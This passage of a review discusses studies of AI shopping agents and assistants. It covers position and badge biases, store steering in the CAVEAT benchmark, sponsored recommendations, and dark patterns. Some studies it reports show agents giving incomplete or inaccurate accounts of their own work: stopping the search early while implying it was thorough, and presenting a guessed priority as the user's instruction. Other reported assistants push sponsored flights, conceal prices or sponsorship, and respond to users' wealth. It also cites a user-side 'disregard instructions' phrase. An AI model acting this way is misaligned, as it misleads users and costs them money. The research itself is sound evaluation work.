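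They recruited 50 people in the United States, and 40 finished the study. Each person answered a 15-minute survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, then installed a browser extension that recorded what they did. Each then used Rufus for two shopping tasks. Half of the tasks were practical (buying a monitor or a chair), and half were more a matter of taste (buying a wedding outfit or a hiking jacket). One task was to "pick a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution", almost exactly the request in the example above. People put their choice in the cart to show that they intended to buy it, but the tasks were hypothetical and they did not have to pay.

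For each person, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description drawn from the survey and told it to shop as that person would. The simulated shoppers did the same tasks with Rufus and answered the same questions afterwards. This produced 80 sessions by people and 80 by simulated shoppers.

| Average per session | People | Simulated shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
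| Recommended items opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions followed | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Clicks of any kind | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

Sun and colleagues report an F1 of 0.9 for the decision to buy or not, but the simulated shopper and its human counterpart chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Their paths through the site had a similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that simulated shoppers explore more widely than people. The simulated shoppers opened more of the items that Rufus recommended, but people clicked about twice as often overall, so people may have done more of their exploring outside the conversation with Rufus.

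The written feedback also differed. People complained that Rufus assumed the wrong gender when they shopped for clothes, or that it showed fewer options than an ordinary search. The simulated shoppers almost never reported frustration and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised, so a company that relied on their feedback would have missed these faults.

### What the agreement figures show

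The F1 of 0.9 is nearly meaningless. Sun and colleagues report that all of the people chose something to buy, so a program that ignored the person and always bought something would have perfect precision and recall, for an F1 of 1.0, slightly better than the simulated shoppers. For the same reason, the study can't show whether a simulated shopper can predict when its person would decline to buy. Visa's test was more informative about this because in some of its scenarios the right decision was to buy nothing.

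The paper also gives two counts of the sessions in which simulated shoppers added a product to the cart, 76 of 80 in one place and all 80 in another. The count of 76 fits the reported result better, because F1 would be 1.0 if every person and every simulated shopper had added something. With 76, precision is 100%, recall is 95% and F1 is 0.97. If the researchers counted only the 40 outfit and jacket sessions, where the instructions left the decision open, and all four refusals happened there, F1 would be 0.95.

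The 1.3% overlap is one match in 80 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7%. More importantly, it needs to be compared with how often two people choose the same product. One hint in the paper is that 23% of people's choices, or about 18 of the 80, were duplicates.

If about 20 people did each of the four tasks, there were 760 possible pairs of people shopping for the same thing. Two people picked at random from the same task would have agreed 1.2% of the time if the 18 duplicate choices were nine matching pairs, or 2.4% if they were six groups of three. The rate would be higher if a few products were very popular. On these assumptions, a simulated shopper agreed with the person it was based on about as often as a stranger would have. The low overlap is therefore not evidence that the simulated shoppers chose badly, or that the detailed personal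 descriptions helped them choose what their person would.

An even better baseline would be the same people repeating the task a month later. Amazon sells many similar monitors, so someone might well pick a different one the second time.

An example from the paper shows how strict it is to require an exact product match. A participant chose a 27-inch LG monitor, and the simulated counterpart chose an MSI monitor. This counts as a mismatch in the study, even though both monitors have 4K resolution and resolution was the only thing they were told to maximise. Whether either choice was right depends on whether Amazon had a higher-resolution monitor within the budget that day.

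Path similarity has a related problem. Sun and colleagues counted the actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one path into the other, and adjusted for length. People produced about 27 recorded events per session, and simulated shoppers produced about 10 actions. If the researchers compared the full records, the typical similarity could hardly exceed 0.38, even if the person had done everything the simulated shopper did, in the same order. The score of 0.11 is still low, but part of the gap may come from what the browser extension recorded.

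The paper is also inconsistent about opinions. On average, people were more satisfied with their products than the simulated shoppers were, by a statistically significant margin, yet the paper concludes that the agents overestimated satisfaction. The introduction and a heading report that the simulated shoppers had a stronger preference for Rufus over ordinary search, but the text under that heading reports that people's preference was significantly stronger. The table comparing the two groups covers messages, items opened and paths, but not full carts or preferences, so it doesn't settle either contradiction.

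The satisfaction scores need some caution because they can't show how well the monitor would have worked for the shopper at home. People rated a product they had never received, and a model generated the simulated shoppers' ratings from a profile and a record of the session.

### Choosing as the shopper would, or choosing what serves the shopper

A simulated shopper should copy the person it simulates, including their bad habits. A shopping agent has a different job, but there is still a reasonable case for making it imitate its user.

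People's choices reflect preferences they never put into words. Someone who always buys the same brand may have had bad experiences with the others, or may simply like it. An agent that picks a different brand because its specifications are better replaces the shopper's judgment with its developer's. Imitating the shopper's past choices also makes an agent predictable, so the shopper can hand over a routine purchase without wondering what will arrive.

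Shoppers in the Rufus study sent about two messages and opened about one recommended item per session. A choice made that quickly isn't strong evidence of what someone wants from a $400 monitor, and it may only show which item appeared first. This is one reason for an agent to serve shoppers' goals rather than copy their behavior. Many people will use an agent to look through 50 listings because they would find it tedious to do themselves, and an agent that copied their shortcuts would lose that advantage.

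Whether to judge an agent against the facts or against the shopper's own choices depends on the request. A request for the monitor with the highest resolution has a factual answer, so an agent fails if it knowingly buys a lower-resolution one because the shopper would have. Wedding outfits have no such ranking, so the shopper's past choices are among the best evidence available, though they are hard to use. In *AgenticShop*, Claude Sonnet 4 met 30% of shoppers' checklists for electronics but only 21% for clothing.

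When an agent and its user choose different products, researchers could test whose choice was better by showing the user both side by side, with the same facts about each and no indication of who picked which. If the user prefers the agent's choice, the agent has improved on the user's own search, but if they prefer their original choice, it has probably missed an unstated preference. People may recognise and favour what they chose before, so the test would work best with someone who shopped a few weeks earlier.

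Before ordering, a shopping agent could offer the same comparison by telling the shopper that the 4K monitor they would normally buy costs $329 and that one with 78% more pixels costs $60 more. With one question, the agent would let the shopper decide whether their usual choice was a preference or just the result of a short search.

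## Rankings, sponsored listings and recommendations

An agent can offer its user a 5K monitor instead of the usual 4K one only if it has found the 5K monitor. The store has a lot of control over that, because it orders the results, awards badges and decides when to show the full price. The order is useful to the agent because stores rank partly by relevance, and LASER probably owed much of its success on Amazon to Amazon's search engine. But stores also sell places near the top and promote products that earn them more. A product may rank first because it fits the request, because someone paid for the spot, or both, and the agent usually can't tell how much each reason counted.

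To measure how a product's position and badges affect an agent's choice, researchers have to change one of them while keeping everything else the same. They can't do that at will on Amazon's pages, so the results below come from copies of stores and written lists of options.

### Moving products around a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. It displays eight real Amazon products of one type, such as fitness watches or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to buy whatever would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, assigning badges at random, and slightly changing prices, ratings and review counts. Because the positions were shuffled, if agents chose products in the top row more often,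 the row itself had to be the reason.

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score. A product's chance of being chosen is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. If a change adds β to a product's score, its chance rises from *p* to

*p* × *e*^β / (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*^β)

The table applies the formula to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The two rows about position use the published estimates as inputs.

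| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Same move, with a "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three models penalized products for being sponsored. But a seller who buys an ad gets the position as well as the label, and for two of the models the benefit of the position far outweighed the penalty for the label.

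The badge had an even larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the estimates, adding the "Overall Pick" badge to a product could offset a 138% price increase for that model. If that holds for such a large change, a monitor could be as attractive to the model at $380 with the badge as at $160 without it.

The models also preferred different columns. If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would be chosen 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 is estimated to choose the top-left product 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 is estimated to choose it less than 12% of the time and to prefer the one beside it. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top. A model update may therefore change which products an agent picks, even if the shopper changes nothing.

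When Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain text list of product data, the agents still favoured certain ranks and the badge, so better page reading would not remove these biases. Checkout protocols and structured catalogues would not remove them either, though they prevent many of the mistakes agents make with buttons and menus. Telling the agent to ignore position had little effect. Telling it to put price first as well made it much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but it still somewhat favoured certain positions.

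Some agents also missed advantages that should have been decisive. When researchers made one product slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 still chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Both errors became rarer as the price and rating differences grew.

Sellers can exploit these habits. The researchers asked a model to rewrite a product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, although three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect.

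ACES tests only how agents choose a product. The agents couldn't open a product page or search again, and in the main experiment they had no stated requirements. ACES also didn't test people on the same pages.

### Seventeen models and a human baseline

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both AI agents and people in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page and alters it before the agent receives it. They ran it on a simulated store, where the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a "nudge" under one product's name, such as a line claiming that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same products.

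The table gives the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Who chose | Product viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
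| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whichever product it saw first. Of the 17 models, 14 favoured the higher-rated product by more than 30 points. When the researchers gave both products the same rating, many models chose by price instead, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93. When ratings and prices were both equal, the nudge often determined the choice, and its effect on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53.

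Some of these large effects reflect sensible choices. If two products have the same price and rating, and Wirecutter really recommends one of them, it makes sense to buy that one. The "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" nudge saves money for anyone who can use two. A rational shopper would let a small advantage settle a choice between near-equals every time, which would look like a very large effect in this kind of test. Choosing by viewing order is harder to defend, because the researchers randomised it.

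The human baseline is also limited, despite the 80,000 trials. People took part only in the version where ratings and prices varied, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-5's 53 points. Of the four human effects in the table, only the nudge was statistically significant. Still, most agents relied on ratings much more than these people did. Cherep and colleagues cite research finding that customer ratings are often a poor measure of objective quality, so this reliance may not serve shoppers well.

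ABxLab also tested agents that were given a description of their user. The nudges had almost no effect when the user was described as distrusting experts. When the user was described as valuing expert recommendations highly, the agents followed the nudge nearly every time and mostly ignored price and ratings. A mild remark such as "I'm on a tight budget" could therefore affect an agent's choices much more than the shopper intended.

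### The same store with and without steering

Neither experiment can show whether an agent bought the wrong product, because neither defined a correct choice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published *CAVEAT* in September 2026. Each of its requests has one best answer, and agents also have to search a whole store to find it.

The user-optimal product is the one with the highest *U*, the shopper's objective. The store may have its own objective, such as advertising income, and the researchers call the store incentive-misaligned for a given purchase if pursuing that objective can favour a different product. The same ranking could therefore suit one shopper and mislead another. A steering mechanism is a way for the store to pursue its objective through what it shows first, how it presents products, or how hard they are to inspect.

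Each task exists in two versions. The matched control has no steering, and the steered version has the same request, products, facts and prices but a different presentation. If *R* is the optimal purchase rate, then

loss from steering = *R*(matched control) − *R*(steered store)

Subtracting one rate from the other removes failures unrelated to steering. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time in both versions performs poorly, but steering has not lowered its success rate.

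The researchers built nine replicas of popular marketplaces, including grocery, lodging, sneaker and general retail sites. Each of the 52 standard tasks has about 70 products. A request contains hard requirements and comparative preferences, and exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference. In the steered version, the store promotes six other products chosen at random. The store never displays a false price or specification, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it buys.

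Five models, each from a different family, attempted every task three times in each version. They bought the user-optimal product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The agents bought one of the six promoted products in 1.3% of runs when the store did not promote them and in 62.8% when it did, so confusion from a busier page does not alone explain the drop.

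Most of the failures also fell well short of the best available choice. *CAVEAT* scores each purchase from 0 to 1, and under steering the wrong purchases averaged about 0.11. A product that breaks a hard requirement scores 0. Otherwise, *CAVEAT* takes the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved on each preference, squares it, and averages the results. For example, if a shopper wants the cheapest suitable monitor under $400 and the cheapest one costs $200, an agent that pays $300 has achieved half of the possible saving, so it scores 0.5² = 0.25.

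### Which mechanisms did the damage

GPT-5.6 Sol with low effort then faced each mechanism separately in the general store, on 20 tasks with three attempts each.

| Mechanism | How it might appear to someone buying a monitor | Optimal purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Paid listings take the top places | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | The default order buries the 5K monitor | 75.0% |
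| Drip pricing | The results give a price for the 27-inch version only | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | The store has already selected a stand or a warranty | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | A discount badge makes the 4K monitor look like a bargain | 93.3% |
| Friction | Reaching or correcting some choices takes extra steps | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | The 4K monitor carries a badge and more prominent reviews | 96.7% |
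| Scarcity and social proof | The store notes low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
| All eight together | | 51.7% |

The four smallest drops in optimal purchases amount to between one and four runs out of 60, which chance could easily explain, so the paper's conclusion that every mechanism reduces optimal purchases is too strong. The two largest drops come from mechanisms that control what the agent sees first. With all eight mechanisms combined, the drop was 48 points, and sponsored placement alone accounted for most of it. The eight separate drops add up to 105 points, so the mechanisms seem to exploit many of the same weaknesses.

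Badges barely mattered in *CAVEAT*, although the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES had doubled or even quadrupled a product's chances of being chosen. This may be partly because *CAVEAT* tested newer models. Another likely reason is that ACES asked for something suitable for a typical person, while *CAVEAT* named measurable criteria. An agent has less reason to rely on the store's opinion when it knows it needs the lightest laptop than when it has no criteria. This fits ABxLab's findings on user descriptions. A clear request seems to protect well against badges but much less against ranking, since the agent can't apply its criteria to products it never sees.

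### Stronger models and more reasoning

More capable models resisted steering better. In the steered general store, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason, made almost no optimal purchases, and neither did GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. At the same effort, GPT-5.5 made the optimal purchase 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, with 11.7% for Terra and 0% for Luna.

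More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.7% to 90.0%. Without steering, the model already bought the right product every time at low effort, so the improvement must come from greater resistance to steering rather than better shopping in general. GPT-5.5's score rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

Luna bought promoted products in only 13.3% of runs, less often than Sol did with low effort, but its purchases scored 0.011 on average. It was apparently failing at the task for reasons other than steering. Luna would have looked fairly robust in a test that only counted how often agents buy promoted products.

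GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.0% result with high effort did not hold in a larger store. *CAVEAT* has five harder tasks, each with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. On these tasks, the model again succeeded in 90.0% of runs without steering, but with steering it made no optimal purchase in 50 attempts.

### Stopping the search too soon

All 50 of those runs ended on the first page of results. Promoted products filled the most prominent places on that page, and some of them met the hard requirements, so the agent compared a few acceptable options and bought one. A shopper who asked for a monitor would get a functional 4K screen, but the agent's report would not indicate that it had looked at about 1% of the catalogue.

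To test this failure, which they call premature search closure, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. When the product was in its ordinary place, agents opened it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Visibility alone can't explain the purchases, because agents had already opened the product in most runs and rejected it. An agent that finds an acceptable product early may stop searching before it reaches a better one.

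Stopping early is often reasonable. If the store listed products in random order, the first ten would give a fair idea of the rest, and examining 2,000 more would rarely be worth the time. Stopping early fails when somebody has chosen which ten come first. People also stop early. In Sun and colleagues' study, shoppers who used Amazon's assistant opened about one recommended item per session. But a person knows how little they looked at, while someone who delegates the search may assume that the agent was thorough.

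### Taking a priority from word order

A shopper might ask for a laptop with the lowest weight and the longest battery life. In *CAVEAT*, one laptop is best on both, so an agent that finds it doesn't have to decide which matters more. An agent that stops searching before then has to choose between a lighter laptop and a longer-lasting one without knowing which the shopper cares about more.

On the five large-catalogue tasks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort and changed only the order of two preferences in the request. When preference A came first, the agent bought the product best on A, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs. When B came first, it bought the one best on B in 41 of 50. In its reasoning, the agent often wrote that the user wanted to prioritise the first preference. The researchers call this objective drift.

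The agent presented its guess as the shopper's own instruction. The guess has some merit as a way to break a tie, since people often mention what matters most to them first. But a shopper who reads "I prioritised weight, as you asked" has no reason to suspect that a lighter laptop with a longer battery life was available. The experiment also shows that word order alone can shift the agent's goal. A store that highlights weight in every promoted listing might shift it too, though the researchers did not test that separately.

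### Buying before the price is settled

The researchers identified 23 runs in which an agent found the user-optimal product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a decisive fact. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the price the shopper would pay. These runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and store version. In 13 of those combinations, another attempt succeeded because the agent handled the fact correctly.

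An agent can make this mistake in a store that isn't steering anyone, as the section on reading pages explained, but a store can also cause it deliberately by delaying information. With drip pricing, the store shows only part of the price at first and adds the rest later. In *CAVEAT*, the search results gave the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the shopper needed appeared only on the product page.

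Suppose a shopper wants a 32-inch monitor for at most $400, and the results list one monitor at $349 and another at $389. The $349 price is for a 27-inch version, and the 32-inch version costs $429. The $389 monitor is already 32 inches. Both listed prices are correct, but an agent that ranks the monitors by them will put the wrong one first. If it doesn't check the price again before buying, it will spend $40 more than it needed to and exceed the shopper's limit.

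When drip pricing was the only mechanism, GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort made 35 wrong purchases in 60 runs. All 35 were of the drip-priced product, whereas random misreading would have produced a mixture of errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, also at low effort, made ten wrong purchases in 60 runs, so a stronger model helps a good deal here.

The obvious remedy is to compare the final price of every serious candidate. That takes more work on real sites than in *CAVEAT*, where an agent can determine the final price from the product page. Most of the stores that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could classify left tax or shipping out of the prices shown before the cart, so an agent would have to take each candidate to the checkout, read the total and leave without ordering.

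### A fixed specification and a check before buying

The researchers then built a harness to counter the three failures. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a task specification, which is a structured list of hard requirements, comparative preferences, and any priorities the shopper stated. This list stays fixed for the whole run, so a sales message or an odd phrase can't gradually change it.

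The second part is a verification tool that the agent can call before it buys. The agent must show from the store's pages that it has covered the available products, for example by quoting the total number of results. It must also resolve any missing or conflicting fact that could change the decision. It may exclude a product only if the product fails a hard requirement, or if another eligible product is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. The harness has no access to the right answer or the list of promoted products.

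An agent with this harness also spends longer on each task, and that alone might have explained an improvement. The researchers therefore tested a third version that had no specification or tool but received similar advice in its prompt, which told it to stick to the user's stated priorities, search widely and verify before buying.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort, general store | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, 2,112 products |
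|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Advice in the prompt | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Specification and verification tool | 66.7% | 80.0% |

In the general store, the agent took 1.9 times as many steps with the advice and 2.3 times as many with the full harness. The extra effort was similar, but the harness gained 55 points and the advice 18. An agent told to search widely still has to judge when it has searched widely enough, which it was getting wrong, whereas the tool requires it to provide evidence.

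On the large catalogue, the verification tool alone reached 66.7% and the specification alone 6.7%. Each version had only 15 runs, so one run changes the score by almost seven points, but chance probably doesn't explain a gap of nine runs. The gap also makes sense, because an accurate list of preferences can't help the agent while it is still on page 1 of 88.

The new harness helped a small model only slightly. On 16 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights can be downloaded, made no optimal purchases with the ordinary harness and two in 48 runs (4.2%) with the new one. This matters for privacy because a model of that size could run on the shopper's own equipment without sending a purchase history to anyone.

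The researchers then trained the model to follow the procedure, starting with examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in a separate, simpler store. Next, they let the model shop for laptops and trained it on what Sol would have done at each point the model reached, including after its own mistakes. With the harness, the trained model did better on other types of product, but it still bought the right one only 22.9% of the time.

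In a small store, anyone who can afford the strongest model may find it simpler to increase reasoning effort than to add a special harness. GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort and no special harness reached 90.0% on the tasks where Terra with the harness reached 66.7%. In the large catalogue, Sol needed both high effort and the harness.

### From the replicas to real stores

*CAVEAT* turns on all eight mechanisms at once and never promotes the product that the shopper should buy, so the 61-point loss doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong on Amazon. A real store's favoured product is sometimes the right one. Nobody knows how often the store's interests conflict with the shopper's, but if they did in 40% of purchases and the loss in those were 61 points, steering would reduce the overall score by about 24 points, or less if good promotions helped some of the other shoppers.

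Giving each task a single best answer makes the results clear but the tasks unlike most shopping. In a real store, the lightest laptop seldom has the longest battery life, so the agent would have to weigh one against the other. Several purchases would often be defensible, so buying the second-best product might leave the shopper only slightly worse off. The verification tool also depends on the agent being able to cover the whole catalogue. Opening 88 pages of results on a live site could trigger its bot detection, and an agent couldn't practically check every product in a search that returns tens of thousands. If the store offers sorting by resolution, that would be a much quicker way to find the 5K monitor.

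In other respects, the test may be too easy. It left out fake reviews, invented former prices and false claims of low stock, all of which exist on real sites. It also had no human shoppers in the steered stores, and a person faced with 2,112 products and a first page full of promotions might do no better than the agents.

The strongest model in *CAVEAT* dates from July 2026, and given how much each generation has improved, current agents may be harder to steer. The finding most likely to last comes from the large catalogue, where a model that could clearly solve the task stopped solving it once the store rearranged the results.

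### When the assistant's operator has a sponsor

The company that runs an assistant, like the store, can have an interest in what the assistant recommends. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, examines how models handle conflicts between the company's interests and the shopper's.

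In one experiment, 23 models acted as a booking assistant on a travel site. The system prompt, which gives the model the operator's instructions before the user writes anything, encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for help choosing between two comparable flights, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much. The experiment did not use a real site, and the assistants only recommended flights.

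Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The prompt left the choice open, and the differences between models show that refusing was possible, so the instructions alone don't explain these recommendations.

The assistants also treated users differently according to how rich they seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

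α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the user's wealth, and *r* is the site's commission. A large β means that the burden on the user strongly affects the model's recommendation, and a large γ means that the company's income does. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

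*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model seems to have based its recommendations on whether the user could afford the expensive flight, even though the cheaper one would have served a rich user just as well. Shoppers who give an assistant a detailed profile may therefore be revealing how expensive a recommendation they would accept, much as a profile can show a seller what they would pay.

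In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 with reasoning still brought up the sponsored alternative in about 94% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but among replies that mentioned the sponsored one, an average of 21% concealed its price and 65% didn't make clear that it was sponsored.

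Measured rates of concealment depend heavily on which model grades the replies. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, GPT-4o found concealed sponsorship in 33% of them, GPT-4o mini in 34% and an open-weight model in only 5%. The judges also disagreed on the simpler question of which flight the assistant recommended, with the sponsored share ranging from 47% to 71%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although every judge found that the assistant often recommended the sponsored flight.

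### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested whether a user could undo the operator's influence by adding a sentence to the request. They ran 100 trials of each sentence on each of ten open-weight models and two OpenAI models.

| Added to the request | Sponsored flight recommended, open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
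| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective sentence asked for a table and told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight. The paper's title emphasizes the table, but the rule worked nearly as well without one. This suggests that users gain most by stating how to choose, and that a table may help a little more. An operator's instruction to protect users was less effective. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, its rate fell from 45% to 26%.

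A sentence in the prompt was enough here but helped little in *CAVEAT*, where even a long set of instructions brought Terra only to 30.0%. The travel assistant only had to choose between two flights it could already see, while *CAVEAT*'s agents first had to find the right product. An instruction such as "Choose the monitor with the highest resolution under $400" should protect a shopper from a sponsored recommendation when the agent is choosing between two visible monitors, but it won't make the agent open the second page.

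Some evidence suggests that people follow sponsored advice from a chatbot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A chatbot that actively promoted these books led many more people to choose one than ordinary placement in search results did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the researchers found no significant evidence that those who had talked to the chatbot valued their books less. This is mildly reassuring about e-books, where one choice may be about as good as another, but it is little evidence about purchases such as flights, where a sponsored option might cost twice as much.

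*CAVEAT*'s harness offers less protection here because the company with the sponsor also controls the harness. The user can still add a rule about price, but has little reason to suspect that the assistant needs one if it doesn't mention its sponsor.

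## Deceptive page design and planted instructions

The store in *CAVEAT* never displayed a false price or specification, but real stores sometimes do worse than promote the wrong product. Some use dark patterns, which are interface designs that push or trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a warranty to the order. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

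Designers build dark patterns for people, who skim pages and click from habit. An agent reads a page differently, so the tricks that mislead it can differ from those that mislead most people.

### How each control catches an agent

| Control | How it might look to someone buying the monitor | How it can catch an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected extra | The store has already ticked a monthly protection plan | The request gives the agent no reason to touch the box, and doing nothing buys the plan |
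| Disguised button | An advert looks like the store's own checkout button | The list of page elements may include the button's text but not the small "Advertisement" label above it |
| Hidden cost | A fee appears only after a click on "See extra fee" | The agent can finish the task without that click |
| False urgency | A pop-up claims that the 4K monitor will soon be gone forever | The model takes the claim as evidence that the monitor is good |
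| Obstructed refusal | Accepting a membership takes one click and refusing it takes four | The agent takes the shortest way back to its task |
| Trick wording | One option reads "I do not want no notification" | The model has to untangle the double negative |

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) identifies three common failures in the reasoning of agents that fell for such tricks, including never noticing the trick and believing it. One agent that believed a trick chose an air fryer marked down from $1,669.99 to $882.90 as the better value, although the alternative also cost $882.90.

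In the third group, the agent recognised the trick but still chose the wrong answer. One site had a question about whether the user would "oppose not allowing" it to share personal information. The agent identified this as a deceptive double negative and worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but then answered yes, although its aim was to refuse.

### People and agents in the same stores

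*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents and 29 people on live sites. A browser extension inserts a dark pattern into a real store's page as it loads, so the dark pattern is the same every time. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 sites, including Amazon and Target, and covers nine types of dark pattern. The researchers told the people only that they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 thought the stores had made the dark patterns.

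The table shows how often people and three of the agents avoided a trap. Browser Use is an open-source harness that gives the model a screenshot and a list of page elements. Anthropic's Computer Use gives the model only screenshots.

| Dark pattern | People | Browser Use, GPT-5 | Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | Computer Use, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that shames the user for refusing | 85% | 94% | 88% | 97% |
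| Pop-up advert | 86% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| Disguised advert | 60% | 69% | 47% | 84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43% | 52% | 34% |
| Preselected extra | 44% | 37% | 33% | 19% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| All nine types | 68% | 68% | 66% | 62% |

The last two columns use the same model, so the harness probably explains much of the difference between them. Some pop-ups had a close button that was almost invisible in a screenshot but appeared in Browser Use's list of elements. The list was a disadvantage with disguised adverts because it sometimes separated a fake button from the label identifying it as an advert. These explanations come from reading individual runs. Each figure is based on only about 30 encounters, and no difference between two agents, or between an agent and people, was statistically significant for any single pattern.

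In interviews, people described closing pop-ups by reflex, often without reading them. This protects them from adverts but not from pre-ticked boxes or sentences that mean the opposite of what they seem to.

Two details of the scoring may make the agents look worse than they would be in practice. An agent failed the hidden-information test if it never clicked to reveal the fee, even if it might have noticed the fee at checkout. OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and the researchers had another model approve its requests, which a real shopper might have refused.

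### A much wider gap in *DECEPTICON*

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns deceived agents far more often than they deceived people. They tested agents on 600 tasks on mock sites and 100 on saved copies of real pages. On the mock sites, agents fell for the dark pattern in 60% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for people. On the saved pages, agents fell for it in 55% to 71% of runs, compared with 33% for people. Each mock task also had a version without the dark pattern, and agents completed at least 98.7% of those.

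People fell for roughly a third of the traps in both SusBench and *DECEPTICON*. GPT-5 fell for 32% in SusBench and 71% on the mock sites in *DECEPTICON*. It used different harnesses in the two studies, which may account for some of this gap, but the traps also differed.

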